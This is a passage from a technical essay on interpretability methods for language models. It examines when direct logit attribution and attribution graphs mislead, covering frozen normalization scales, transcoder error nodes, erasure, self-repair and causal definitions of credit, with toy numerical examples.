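Their experiment also provides evidence for freezing, since fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. The average error for heads was 49%, but the two experiments measured different things. A single neuron usually writes much less than a head, and replacing it with its average removes less than deleting it would. A shift shared by all logits also counts toward the error on a single logit but doesn't affect the loss. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters most.

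### Growth of the residual stream

A component can have an effect through the scale even when it writes in directions that the unembedding reads. Anything that lengthens the residual stream weakens what the stream already contains after normalization. Later layers can therefore greatly weaken earlier information by writing a lot in other directions, without cancelling any of it.

Suppose the stream in the two-entry example starts as (3, 0), which gives a logit of 1. A later layer adds (0, 4), and the logit falls to 0.6. Another layer adds (0, 4), which leaves the 3 unchanged but makes the stream (3, 8), and the logit falls to 0.35. DLA assigns the whole 0.35 to the component that wrote the 3 and zero to the two later layers, although they lowered the logit by almost two thirds. This correctly accounts for the final logit but doesn't show that the logit was higher before.

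A text's first token is an extreme case of growth. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of its residual stream jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, because of what attention writes there. At other positions, the stream is shorter by nearly a factor of ten. Later layers divide by this larger scale, so whatever the first position contained before the jump reaches them at roughly a seventh of its former strength. An attribution graph uses the recorded scales, so it would get the weakened edges right, but it would have no edge representing the growth that weakened them.

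How much information other positions lose in this way depends on how fast their streams grow and on whether later layers write in the same directions. The arithmetic alone doesn't show that models have learned to use growth to discard information. Conversely, removing a component usually reduces the stream's norm, so normalization amplifies the remaining components, which is one form of self-repair.

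Removing LayerNorm considerably changed how the model processes the first token. The length of that token's residual stream stayed between about 300 and 500, and the share of heads that give the token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. These changes are a good reason to follow Baroni and colleagues' advice to be cautious about using models without LayerNorm as stand-ins for the originals.

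### Does DLA at least rank components correctly?

Many researchers use DLA only to find the most important components, so wrong magnitudes would be acceptable to them if the order were right. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, defend their method on these grounds. They look for attention heads that find an answer in a long text when the question and the relevant passage share few or no words. Their score multiplies what a head writes from each position by the unembedding row of the answer token, and compares the relevant passage with the rest of the text. It doesn't divide by the normalization scale.

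Gema and colleagues argue that this rescaling is approximately the same for all heads when the model produces a given token, so leaving it out changes the magnitudes of the scores but not their order. This is correct for DLA as long as the learned vector $\gamma$ is part of the unembedding row, because every score is then divided by the same positive number.

DLA can rank components differently from their direct effects, because each removal leaves a different scale. Suppose the stream (3, 4) is the sum of two components, (2, 4) and (1, 0). Their DLA values are 0.4 and 0.2, so DLA ranks (2, 4) first. But removing (2, 4) leaves (1, 0), which has a logit of 1, so the direct effect of (2, 4) is −0.4. The direct effect of (1, 0) is 0.153, as before, so ranking by direct effect reverses the order. In the earlier split into three components, DLA happens to give the right order from highest to lowest,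 but the component with the largest absolute effect is (0, 4), whose DLA is zero.

The ranking is safer when every removal changes the scale by a similar amount, because the errors then shift all the values by nearly the same amount. This might hold for heads that write vectors of similar length and direction relative to the stream. It is less plausible for a comparison between a head and a whole MLP layer, and it fails for entropy neurons.

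The defense also holds for only one generated token at a time, but Gema and colleagues' final score averages the unscaled values over many tokens and texts. Suppose head A contributes 6 at a token where the scale is 10 and 1 at a token where the scale is 2, while head B contributes 4 and 2 at the same tokens. Head A ranks higher on the unscaled averages, 3.5 to 3, but head B ranks higher after dividing by the scales, 0.7 to 0.55. The ranking changes because tokens whose residual streams have large norms count for more in the unscaled average than in the logits.

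In practice, the ranking finds heads that matter. Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their queries with an average, which stops their attention from depending on the text. Disabling the 50 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model, reduced its score on a test of such questions from 0.401 to zero. Disabling random heads left the score close to 0.401.

That result is better evidence for the top 50 heads as a group than for any one head's rank. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Activation patching includes indirect effects, so the normalization scale may not be the cause of this disagreement.

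### Logit differences

Researchers often study the difference between two logits, such as those of "Mary" and "John", instead of a single one. Nanda recommends this because whatever raises both names equally cancels, which leaves the part of the computation that chooses between them. The error formula shows that some of the error from the frozen scale cancels too. For tokens $A$ and $B$ with unembedding rows $w_A$ and $w_B$, it becomes

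$$\mathrm{DLA} - \mathrm{DE} = (w_A - w_B) \cdot (r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\right)$$

The bracket is unchanged, but it now multiplies only the amount by which the rest of the stream favors $A$ over $B$.

Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 20 to $A$ and 17 to $B$, and a head's DLA is 1.0 for $A$ and 0.2 for $B$. Removing the head raises the rest's contributions by 2%.

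| | DLA | Error | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Logit of B | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| A minus B | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

For the single logits, the error is large enough to give $B$ the wrong sign, while for the difference DLA is only about 8% too high. The 49% that Baroni and colleagues measured could therefore be much smaller for logit differences, but they didn't report a figure for those.

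How much of the error cancels depends on how evenly the rest of the stream contributes to the logits of the two tokens. If it contributed equally to both, the error would disappear. If it contributed 20 to $A$ and nothing to $B$, the difference would have the same error as the logit of $A$ alone, 0.40. A logit difference therefore works better when the two logits are close than when one is much higher.

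DLA with a frozen scale also misses any component that acts only through the scale. An entropy neuron contributes about the same amount to both tokens, so its DLA for the difference is close to zero. If removing it raised the other components' contributions by 2%, the gap between $A$ and $B$ would widen from 3 to 3.06, and DLA with a frozen scale would miss all of this change in the model's confidence.

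## What do the frozen error terms hide?

An attribution graph also holds fixed the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. In the model, this error depends on the input. When the residual stream changes, the true output and the reconstruction usually change by different amounts, so the error changes too. An upstream feature can therefore influence later layers through the error. The graph omits every such path because its error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

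Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4, so the error is 1. After we remove an upstream feature, both output 2.

| | Original run | Feature removed, true model | Feature removed, error frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP output | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The true output falls by 3, but the frozen model still adds the old error of 1 and predicts a fall of 2. The graph assigns the missing 1 to an error node, which has no causes. Freezing can also overstate an effect. If the MLP's output had fallen only to 4, the predicted fall would still be 2, twice the true fall.

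The mistake in the predicted effect of removing a feature equals the change in the transcoder's error, so even a transcoder with no error on the prompt can still give a wrong prediction. For example, the MLP might output 5 on the prompt and the transcoder might match it exactly, making the error node zero. If removing the feature lowers the MLP's output to 1 but the transcoder's output only to 3, the predicted fall is 2 and the true fall is 4.

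### How large are the errors?

For their largest cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are squared errors, like the training loss, the error vectors are roughly a third and nearly half as long, respectively, as the vectors the transcoders had to reconstruct.

A small error can still have a large effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that split the vector for a concept into two parts. One part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The survey also describes an opposite case, where the direction with the highest variance had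 no effect on the model's behavior after the first token.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. The influence $I$ of a node on the logit is the total strength of all paths from one to the other. If $\epsilon_n$ is the share of node $n$'s input that comes from errors, the two scores are

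$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n I_n (1-\epsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{embeddings}}}{I_{\text{embeddings}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

The completeness score is an average over the nodes that receive edges, weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit ends at an embedding. The walk chooses each edge with a probability equal to its weight and always ends at either an embedding or an error node.

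If every node gets 80% of its input from features and embeddings, completeness is 0.80 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.64 if all paths have two steps and 0.41 if they have four.

Ameisen and colleagues compare two attribution graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. Paths through per-layer transcoders also tend to be longer, averaging 3.7 steps on the Copenhagen prompt, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. If the model uses the steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips, part of the higher replacement score comes from leaving them out.

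The 0.61 that the survey presents as a general score for such graphs comes from this one example. Scores also vary with the kind of prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies both scores to graphs of conversations, where they rise with the number of turns.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but its transcoders leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The comparison is imperfect because the models and prompts differ, but more accurate transcoders don't guarantee a better-scoring graph. Likewise, when Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, the predictions improved but the replacement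 score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Researchers usually read a pruned graph, which leaves out more than the full graph does. For another invented acronym, that of the "International Advanced Security Group", default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, counting pruned nodes as errors. Raising completeness to 0.87 required 236 nodes.

Neither score includes the causes that frozen attention patterns and normalization scales leave out. The Aunt Sally graph could have a perfect score without explaining why the model attended to "Sally".

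### A refusal that can't be traced

In some graphs, the error terms hide nearly all of the model's processing of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for an office macro that would steal passwords, with most of the words scrambled and erratically capitalized. Haiku refused. The graph shows refusal-related features active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace the refusal back to what the model recognized in the request.

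Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual input. It is still a serious limitation, because unusual prompts such as attempted jailbreaks are often the ones that need explaining. Error nodes also blocked the search for what activates the "correct answer" features in the World War II question. Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases they can't trace the important circuits because there are too many error nodes.

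Nobody has published a count of such cases. According to the survey, Anthropic's case studies of Haiku yielded satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, but that figure is the researchers' own rough judgment, and errors are only one possible reason for failure.

Deleting the error nodes isn't an option either. The survey reports that in a related method, which builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The interpretable part of those circuits worked only when the uninterpreted errors were kept.

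### Is the error just noise?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the errors have a lot of structure, so cutting the paths into them may lose more than it would if they were random. ("Dark matter" is the field's name for what a dictionary leaves unexplained.) They studied autoencoders on the residual streams of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation usually predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. It predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder. Larger and smaller autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

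Engels and colleagues then separated the error into the part they could predict linearly and a nonlinear remainder. In middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, the remainder stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew. It also seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the linear part. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. Both parts affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

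Bigger dictionaries may therefore not solve the problem. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as $0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$, where $w$ is the number of features. By this formula, 16,000 features leave 31% unexplained and a million leave 22%, and the share never falls below 18.6% however many features are added. That limit is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might not have it.

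One possible reason for the error is that some of what a model represents isn't sparse. Autoencoders learn some features that are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had wondered whether these were a by-product of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that when autoencoders were retrained with the directions these features span removed from the model's activations, almost no dense features appeared. The features therefore seem to reflect dense signals in the model, and a method that rewards sparsity may leave part of those signals in the error. Training on a narrower domain can reduce another part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text had smaller errors than general-purpose ones, but a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

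One remedy for the linear part of the error is to add a linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, it reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score, probably because the linear connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the connection helped overall.

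Another approach is to look for the causes of the errors. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the error at one layer from the autoencoder features of the components just before it. That would give an error node some incoming edges, but most of the error would remain unexplained. Their percentages may differ for attribution graphs, because they measured what autoencoders miss in the residual stream, while the graphs' error nodes hold what transcoders miss in MLP outputs.

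### Why an exact match is not evidence

The error terms make the local replacement model match the original model on the prompt being studied, whatever transcoder is used. The match would be exact even if the transcoder had random weights, or if its features never activated and the error nodes held the entire MLP outputs. The match is therefore no evidence that the original model works the way the graph describes.

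A small reconstruction error is better evidence, because only an accurate transcoder can achieve it. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function, which would give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

This is hard to judge even when researchers already know something about the mechanism. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small favors a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, and had no clear dependence on the starting year. Another feature contributed only for starting years from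 06 to 14. Many such features together could produce the same comparison as the neurons, but training for sparsity may also have split one general mechanism into narrow cases. Both descriptions fit the output on this prompt, so the exact match doesn't show which is correct.

To predict the effect of a change, a transcoder has to respond to it as the MLP does. For small changes, this means its derivatives should match the MLP's. If they did, the error would stay nearly constant, and freezing it would do little harm.

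*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured this for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the cosine similarity between the transcoders' derivatives and the MLP's was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Almost all of the transcoders' similarity came from features that closely resemble single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalizes differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's during training. Researchers need to test larger changes separately, by perturbing both models and comparing the results.

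### Features that were switched off

Even a transcoder without errors would leave a gap in the graph, because the graph includes only active features. An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so its outgoing edges are zero, but it can still matter that something kept the feature inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their work on hallucination, in which Haiku's features for familiar people and things suppress its "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 from the wording of a question and −4 from features that recognize Michael Jordan. Its preactivation is −1, so it stays off and Haiku answers. Without the −4, the feature would be active at 3 and might lead Haiku to decline. Because the feature is off, a graph of the answer has no node for it and doesn't show that recognizing Michael Jordan suppressed it.

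The local replacement model contains the suppressed feature and would activate it if a researcher removed the suppression. This gap is therefore easier to fill than the one left by frozen errors, if the researcher knows which feature to add to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of each pair. This method requires guessing which comparison will be informative. They also suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate, but Lindsey and colleagues still list identifying important suppressive edges as an open question.

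Reading the transcoder's weights directly, without a prompt, has a similar problem. Many of the weights between features are interference with no role in the computation. One way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are sometimes active together, but this would also discard important connections in which one feature always suppresses another, because those features are never active together.

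## When does a frozen attribution credit something that made no difference?

Besides hiding causes, freezing can give a large score to a component whose removal would barely have changed the output. This happens when a later component cancels what the first one wrote, or when another component would have made up for its absence. The score may still correctly measure what the component wrote towards the token with everything else held at its original value, but it doesn't measure how much the output would have changed without the component.

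### Heads that erase the output of other heads

Elhage and colleagues noted that a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, and speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Later components delete the output of head 2 in layer 0, or L0H2 (both counts start at zero).

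To follow a head's output through the model, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the vector the head wrote and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that all of $b$ is still there, and a ratio of 0 means that none of it is. On 300 samples of training text, L0H2's ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell almost to 0 in the attention layer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads there write in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they remove a median of 91% of its output, and in some cases more than all of it.

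To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2's output or to something else in the text, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the vectors the heads copy from, keeping their attention patterns fixed. After layer 2, 91% of L0H2's output remained, compared with 12% without the subtraction. They conclude that about 85% of the erasure depends on the heads reading L0H2's output.

DLA lists the writing head and the heads that erase its output as separate terms in the final sum. For the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 texts, the DLA of the writing head, L0H2, had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. Taking logit differences therefore doesn't prevent this problem, though it does help with the frozen normalization scale.

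Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They picked four tokens whose unembedding rows align with L0H2's usual output, and wrote prompts that GELU-4L completes with those tokens. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 has a high DLA for "bottom" over "top", but this DLA stayed about the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, across 300 random replacements for each prompt. The same replacements drastically changed the DLA of the four other heads with the highest DLA on each prompt.

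This shows that L0H2 wasn't using the sentence about the cupboard to work out the answer. It doesn't by itself show that the head had no effect on the logit, because a head that promotes "bottom" in every context would still raise it. The evidence for a small net effect comes from the erasure. The four prompts don't show how often DLA makes this error, because the researchers chose the tokens to suit the head.

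An attribution graph should handle this case better than DLA. Its edges sum over all routes through the heads' OV circuits, so an edge from a feature that L0H2 reads would include both the positive contribution and the part that the layer-2 heads remove. Freezing the attention patterns causes little error here because most of the erasure happens through the copied content. If an MLP erases the contribution instead, the negative contribution passes through separate features. The signed total is still correct if the transcoder captures the eraser, but pruning ranks nodes by absolute edge weights, so a writer and its eraser can both look influential even when their effects cancel. If the transcoder misses the eraser, the negative contribution ends up in an error node with no link to the writer.

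### How common is erasure?

Janiak and colleagues closely studied only one head in GELU-4L, a tiny model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a much larger scale in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the vectors that whole layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers averages about −0.2 and is as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If both layers write vectors of the same length, −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

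Interventions showed that a layer's correction grows roughly linearly with the strength of the previous layer's contribution. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a layer's DLA would include features that the next layer removed.

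The pattern is absent in GPT-2, which much DLA research has relied on. GPT-2 may still have erasure, because an average over neighboring layers can miss a single head whose output is erased by a later layer, as happens in GELU-4L. The corrections are also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas components with a high DLA are often in late layers. The cosine similarity between layer outputs therefore doesn't measure how inaccurate DLA is in these models.

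### Components that make up for a missing one

Self-repair is the other main reason a component can have a high DLA but a small total effect. *The Hydra Effect* reports experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how much the logit of the model's top answer fell.

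For most prompts and layers, this fall was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though the replacement also removes information that later layers might use. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

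Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads of several model families, but the amount varied a lot between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others disabling a head that had been promoting the token raised its logit.

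Part of the compensation for a disabled head comes from the final normalization scale. Disabling a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization amplifies everything else in it. For example, if the logit is 15 and the scale shrinks by 2%, the amplification adds about 0.3. That offsets more than half of a direct effect of 0.5, without any response from a later head or MLP.

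On the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect, the normalization scale made up for around 30% of that effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 when calculating this figure, and they treat it as a rough indication. Elsewhere they say the scale accounts for up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored half of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the self-repair.

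Another part of self-repair is anti-erasure. If one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, disabling the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons that do this vary from prompt to prompt. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

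Anti-erasure and a true backup look alike in an ablation experiment but behave differently on the original run. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with two toy models. Let a component write $x = u$, where $u$ comes from the prompt, and let the output be $y = x + f$.

| | Response $f$ | Output on the original run | Output with $x$ set to 0 | Frozen attribution of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-x$ | 0 | 0 | $u$ |
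| Backup | 0 if $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

In both models, removing $x$ does not change the output, yet its frozen attribution is $u$. In the erasure model nothing of $x$ was left in the output, whereas in the backup model the whole output came from $x$.

### Do late layers get too much credit?

DLA favors components that write directly towards the output, which tend to be in later layers. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared single neurons and single attention-head channels in the two halves of a 12-layer model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. The later half had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-scoring components of the later half changed the model's top prediction in 32% of cases, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

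Dividing the ratio of these effects, 1.1, by the ratio of the contributions gives roughly 0.55, close to the factor of 0.53 that Oskin gives for the overcredit. The mismatch was smaller with 64 components removed, where the factor was 0.65, and it didn't always appear in models that others had trained.

The comparison can't show whether late components get too much credit or early ones too little. Early components often contribute by passing information to later ones, and DLA leaves out that contribution by design. The two measures also have different units. A prediction changes only when another token's logit becomes the highest, so removing twice as much of the logit doesn't necessarily change twice as many predictions.

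A second measurement in the same paper compares the actual fall in the target logit with the fall predicted from the removed components' contributions. The actual fall was only 42% of the prediction when 4 components were removed, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are gone. Some of it may come from the normalization scale, since these figures are for a single logit.

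The same model also often had more than one way to reach its answer. Oskin searched for the smallest set of components at the last position that still produced the same token when all the others there were zeroed. The median set had eight of the 46,080 components. Starting the search from a random set often led to a different final set, and in about a fifth of the comparisons the two final sets had no components in common.

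### Two copies of the same content

This kind of redundancy can occur within a single attention head. Suppose the toy head again has scores of 2 and 0 for its two positions, but both positions hold a value of 3, as could happen when a text states the same name twice. The attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the logit is $0.881 \times 3 + 0.119 \times 3 = 3$. The frozen attribution gives 2.64 to position 1 and 0.36 to position 2.

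How much position 1 mattered depends on what we do to it:

| Change at position 1 | Attention weights | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 and 0.119 | 3.00 | |
| Remove its value, keep the attention pattern | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.36 | 2.64 |
| Set its key and value features to zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Delete the token | 1 on position 2 | 3.00 | 0 |

Deleting the token moves all the attention to position 2, which holds the same content. The frozen attribution of 2.64 correctly predicts the effect of replacing the token with one that attracts the same attention but carries nothing useful. It is completely wrong about the effect of deleting the token.

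One could split the credit by deleting the two tokens one after the other and averaging over both orders. In either order, the second deletion removes the whole logit of 3, so each token gets 1.5. The two copies therefore get equal credit, although the head took 88% of its output from one of them.

### Preemption

Whether the 2.64 is spurious depends on what we mean by a cause. Lawyers often use the but-for test: one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose the token wins because its logit is above 2. Position 1 then fails the test, because the logit would still have been 3 without it.

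Philosophers have long known that the but-for test gives the wrong answer in some cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw was not a cause, yet most people would say that it broke the bottle. Cases like this, in which one cause acts before a backup can, are called preemption.

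Halpern's modified definition deals with them by allowing us to hold other things at their actual values. It says that $X = x$ is an actual cause of an event in a given situation if three conditions hold:

1. $X = x$ and the event both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change $X$ to some other value, the event doesn't occur.
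3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In the example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle would still shatter without it, whichever actual facts we held fixed.

*The Hydra Effect* suggests that actual causality might help decide which components are responsible for an output when others would compensate, but it doesn't work this out. To apply Halpern's definition to the toy head, we hold the attention weight on position 2 at its actual value of 0.119 and delete the token at position 1. The logit falls to 0.36, below the 2 needed to win, so position 1 is an actual cause of the win. Position 2 is not, because without its content the logit is still 2.64 with the weights held fixed, and 3 if the head can shift its attention.

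This defense of frozen attribution is an argument from the definition, not a published result, and it applies quite generally. A frozen attribution is a controlled direct effect with everything else held at its actual value, which condition 2 allows. So if subtracting a source's frozen attribution would undo an event, such as a token having the highest logit, the source is an actual cause of that event.

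Everything that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause, because the definition of an actual cause lets us choose which variables to hold fixed, including none. A query feature that directs a head to the right answer can pass the but-for test and still have a frozen attribution of zero.

The definition also determines only whether something caused a particular event, while an attribution is a number. If the toy token needed a logit above 2.8 to win, removing position 2's content with the weights held fixed would make it lose. Position 2 would then also be an actual cause, although its attribution would still be only 0.36. Actual causation therefore supports giving position 1 some credit, but it doesn't justify the ratio of 2.64 to 0.36.

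There is some evidence that real models contain preemption of this kind. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and backup heads in later layers take over if a researcher disables them. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names by themselves on other texts, and when they receive the residual stream that the earlier heads would have read. They hypothesize that the first head able to do the task does it and signals that it is done, so later heads don't repeat it. They note, however, that some heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have backups. If the hypothesis is right, the earlier heads are in Suzy's position, and their high DLA correctly credits them.

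### When a writer triggers its own eraser

The same defense would also credit a component whose effect is erased, which goes too far. Suppose a token's final logit is 5 and its closest rival's is 4. One component adds 2 to the token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Without the first component, the later one would have nothing to erase, and the logit would still be 5. But if we hold the later component's output at −2 and remove the first, the logit falls to 3, below the rival's 4. By Halpern's definition, the first component is therefore an actual cause of the token's winning.

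This seems wrong, because the only danger the writer averted was one it had created. Philosophers call this pattern a short circuit, and the objection goes back to Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007). Suppose a switch turns on a dangerous heater and also opens a sprinkler that stops the heater from causing a fire. If we hold the heater on and imagine that nobody pressed the switch, the sprinkler stays off and the building burns. Pressing the switch would then count as a cause of there being no fire, although without it there would have been no danger. The argument that erasure matches this pattern likewise rests on the definitions.

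Letting the eraser respond would fix this case, since the writer's +2 and the −2 it triggers would cancel. But in the toy head with two copies, the same policy would let the attention respond, and position 1 would lose the credit it should get as a preempting cause. Freezing every response preserves that credit but also credits the writer.

Hall argues that accounts based on structural equations, such as Halpern's, go wrong because they don't distinguish an object's default state from deviations from it. This distinction could separate the cases here. Billy's rock not hitting the bottle and a backup head contributing nothing are defaults, while a running heater and an eraser that subtracts 2 are deviations. A rule that lets us hold a variable fixed only at its default value would therefore keep the credit in cases of preemption and remove it in short circuits.

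Researchers have added defaults to the theory in several ways. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, combined the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition with a theory of defaults to repair what he called a serious defect. Gallow, in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, describes a common version in which we may hold variables only at values at least as default as their actual values. That version wouldn't exclude the eraser, because frozen values are the actual values and so always meet the condition. Critics of Hall's own theory include Hitchcock (2009), who replied with six counterexamples in *Structural Equations and Causation*.

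Neural networks also don't come with default values. A neuron's default could be zero or its average activation, and researchers already disagree about which to use as a baseline in ablations. An attention head's default is even less clear, because its weights always sum to one and it has no resting state in which it attends to nothing. The weight of 0.119 on position 2 isn't obviously a default or a deviation from one, so applying the rule to the toy head gives no clear answer. Some philosophers object to the whole approach. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald notes that people who regard causation as an objective feature of the world have reason to resist making it depend on norms, and instead proposes stricter conditions on which causal models to use.

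## Would it be better to let attributions pass through attention and normalization?

The simplest alternative to freezing is to leave out the stop-gradients. The derivatives then pass through the softmax and the normalization scale, so features that only affect where the model attends receive some attribution. Researchers disagree about whether this improves the attributions.

### The full gradient on the toy head

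In the original toy head, the query feature has a strength of 1, the key feature 2 and the value feature 3, and the logit is 2.64. A method called gradient × input multiplies each feature's strength by the derivative of the logit with respect to it. The value feature gets 2.64, as it did with the pattern frozen. With $a = 0.881$ as the attention weight on position 1, the query and key features each get

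$$q\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial q} = k\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial k} = v\,a(1-a)\,qk = 3 \times 0.105 \times 2 = 0.63$$

That is closer than zero to the actual effect of removing either feature, which lowers the logit by 1.14. The derivative is still too small because the softmax is nearly saturated, so small changes in the score have less effect on a weight that is already close to one. The three attributions add up to 3.90, which matches neither the logit nor the sum of the removal effects (4.93).

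Attribution patching uses the same derivatives to compare two prompts. If an activation is $z_{\text{clean}}$ on one prompt and $z_{\text{corr}}$ on the other, the estimated effect of swapping it on a measure $L$, such as a logit difference, is

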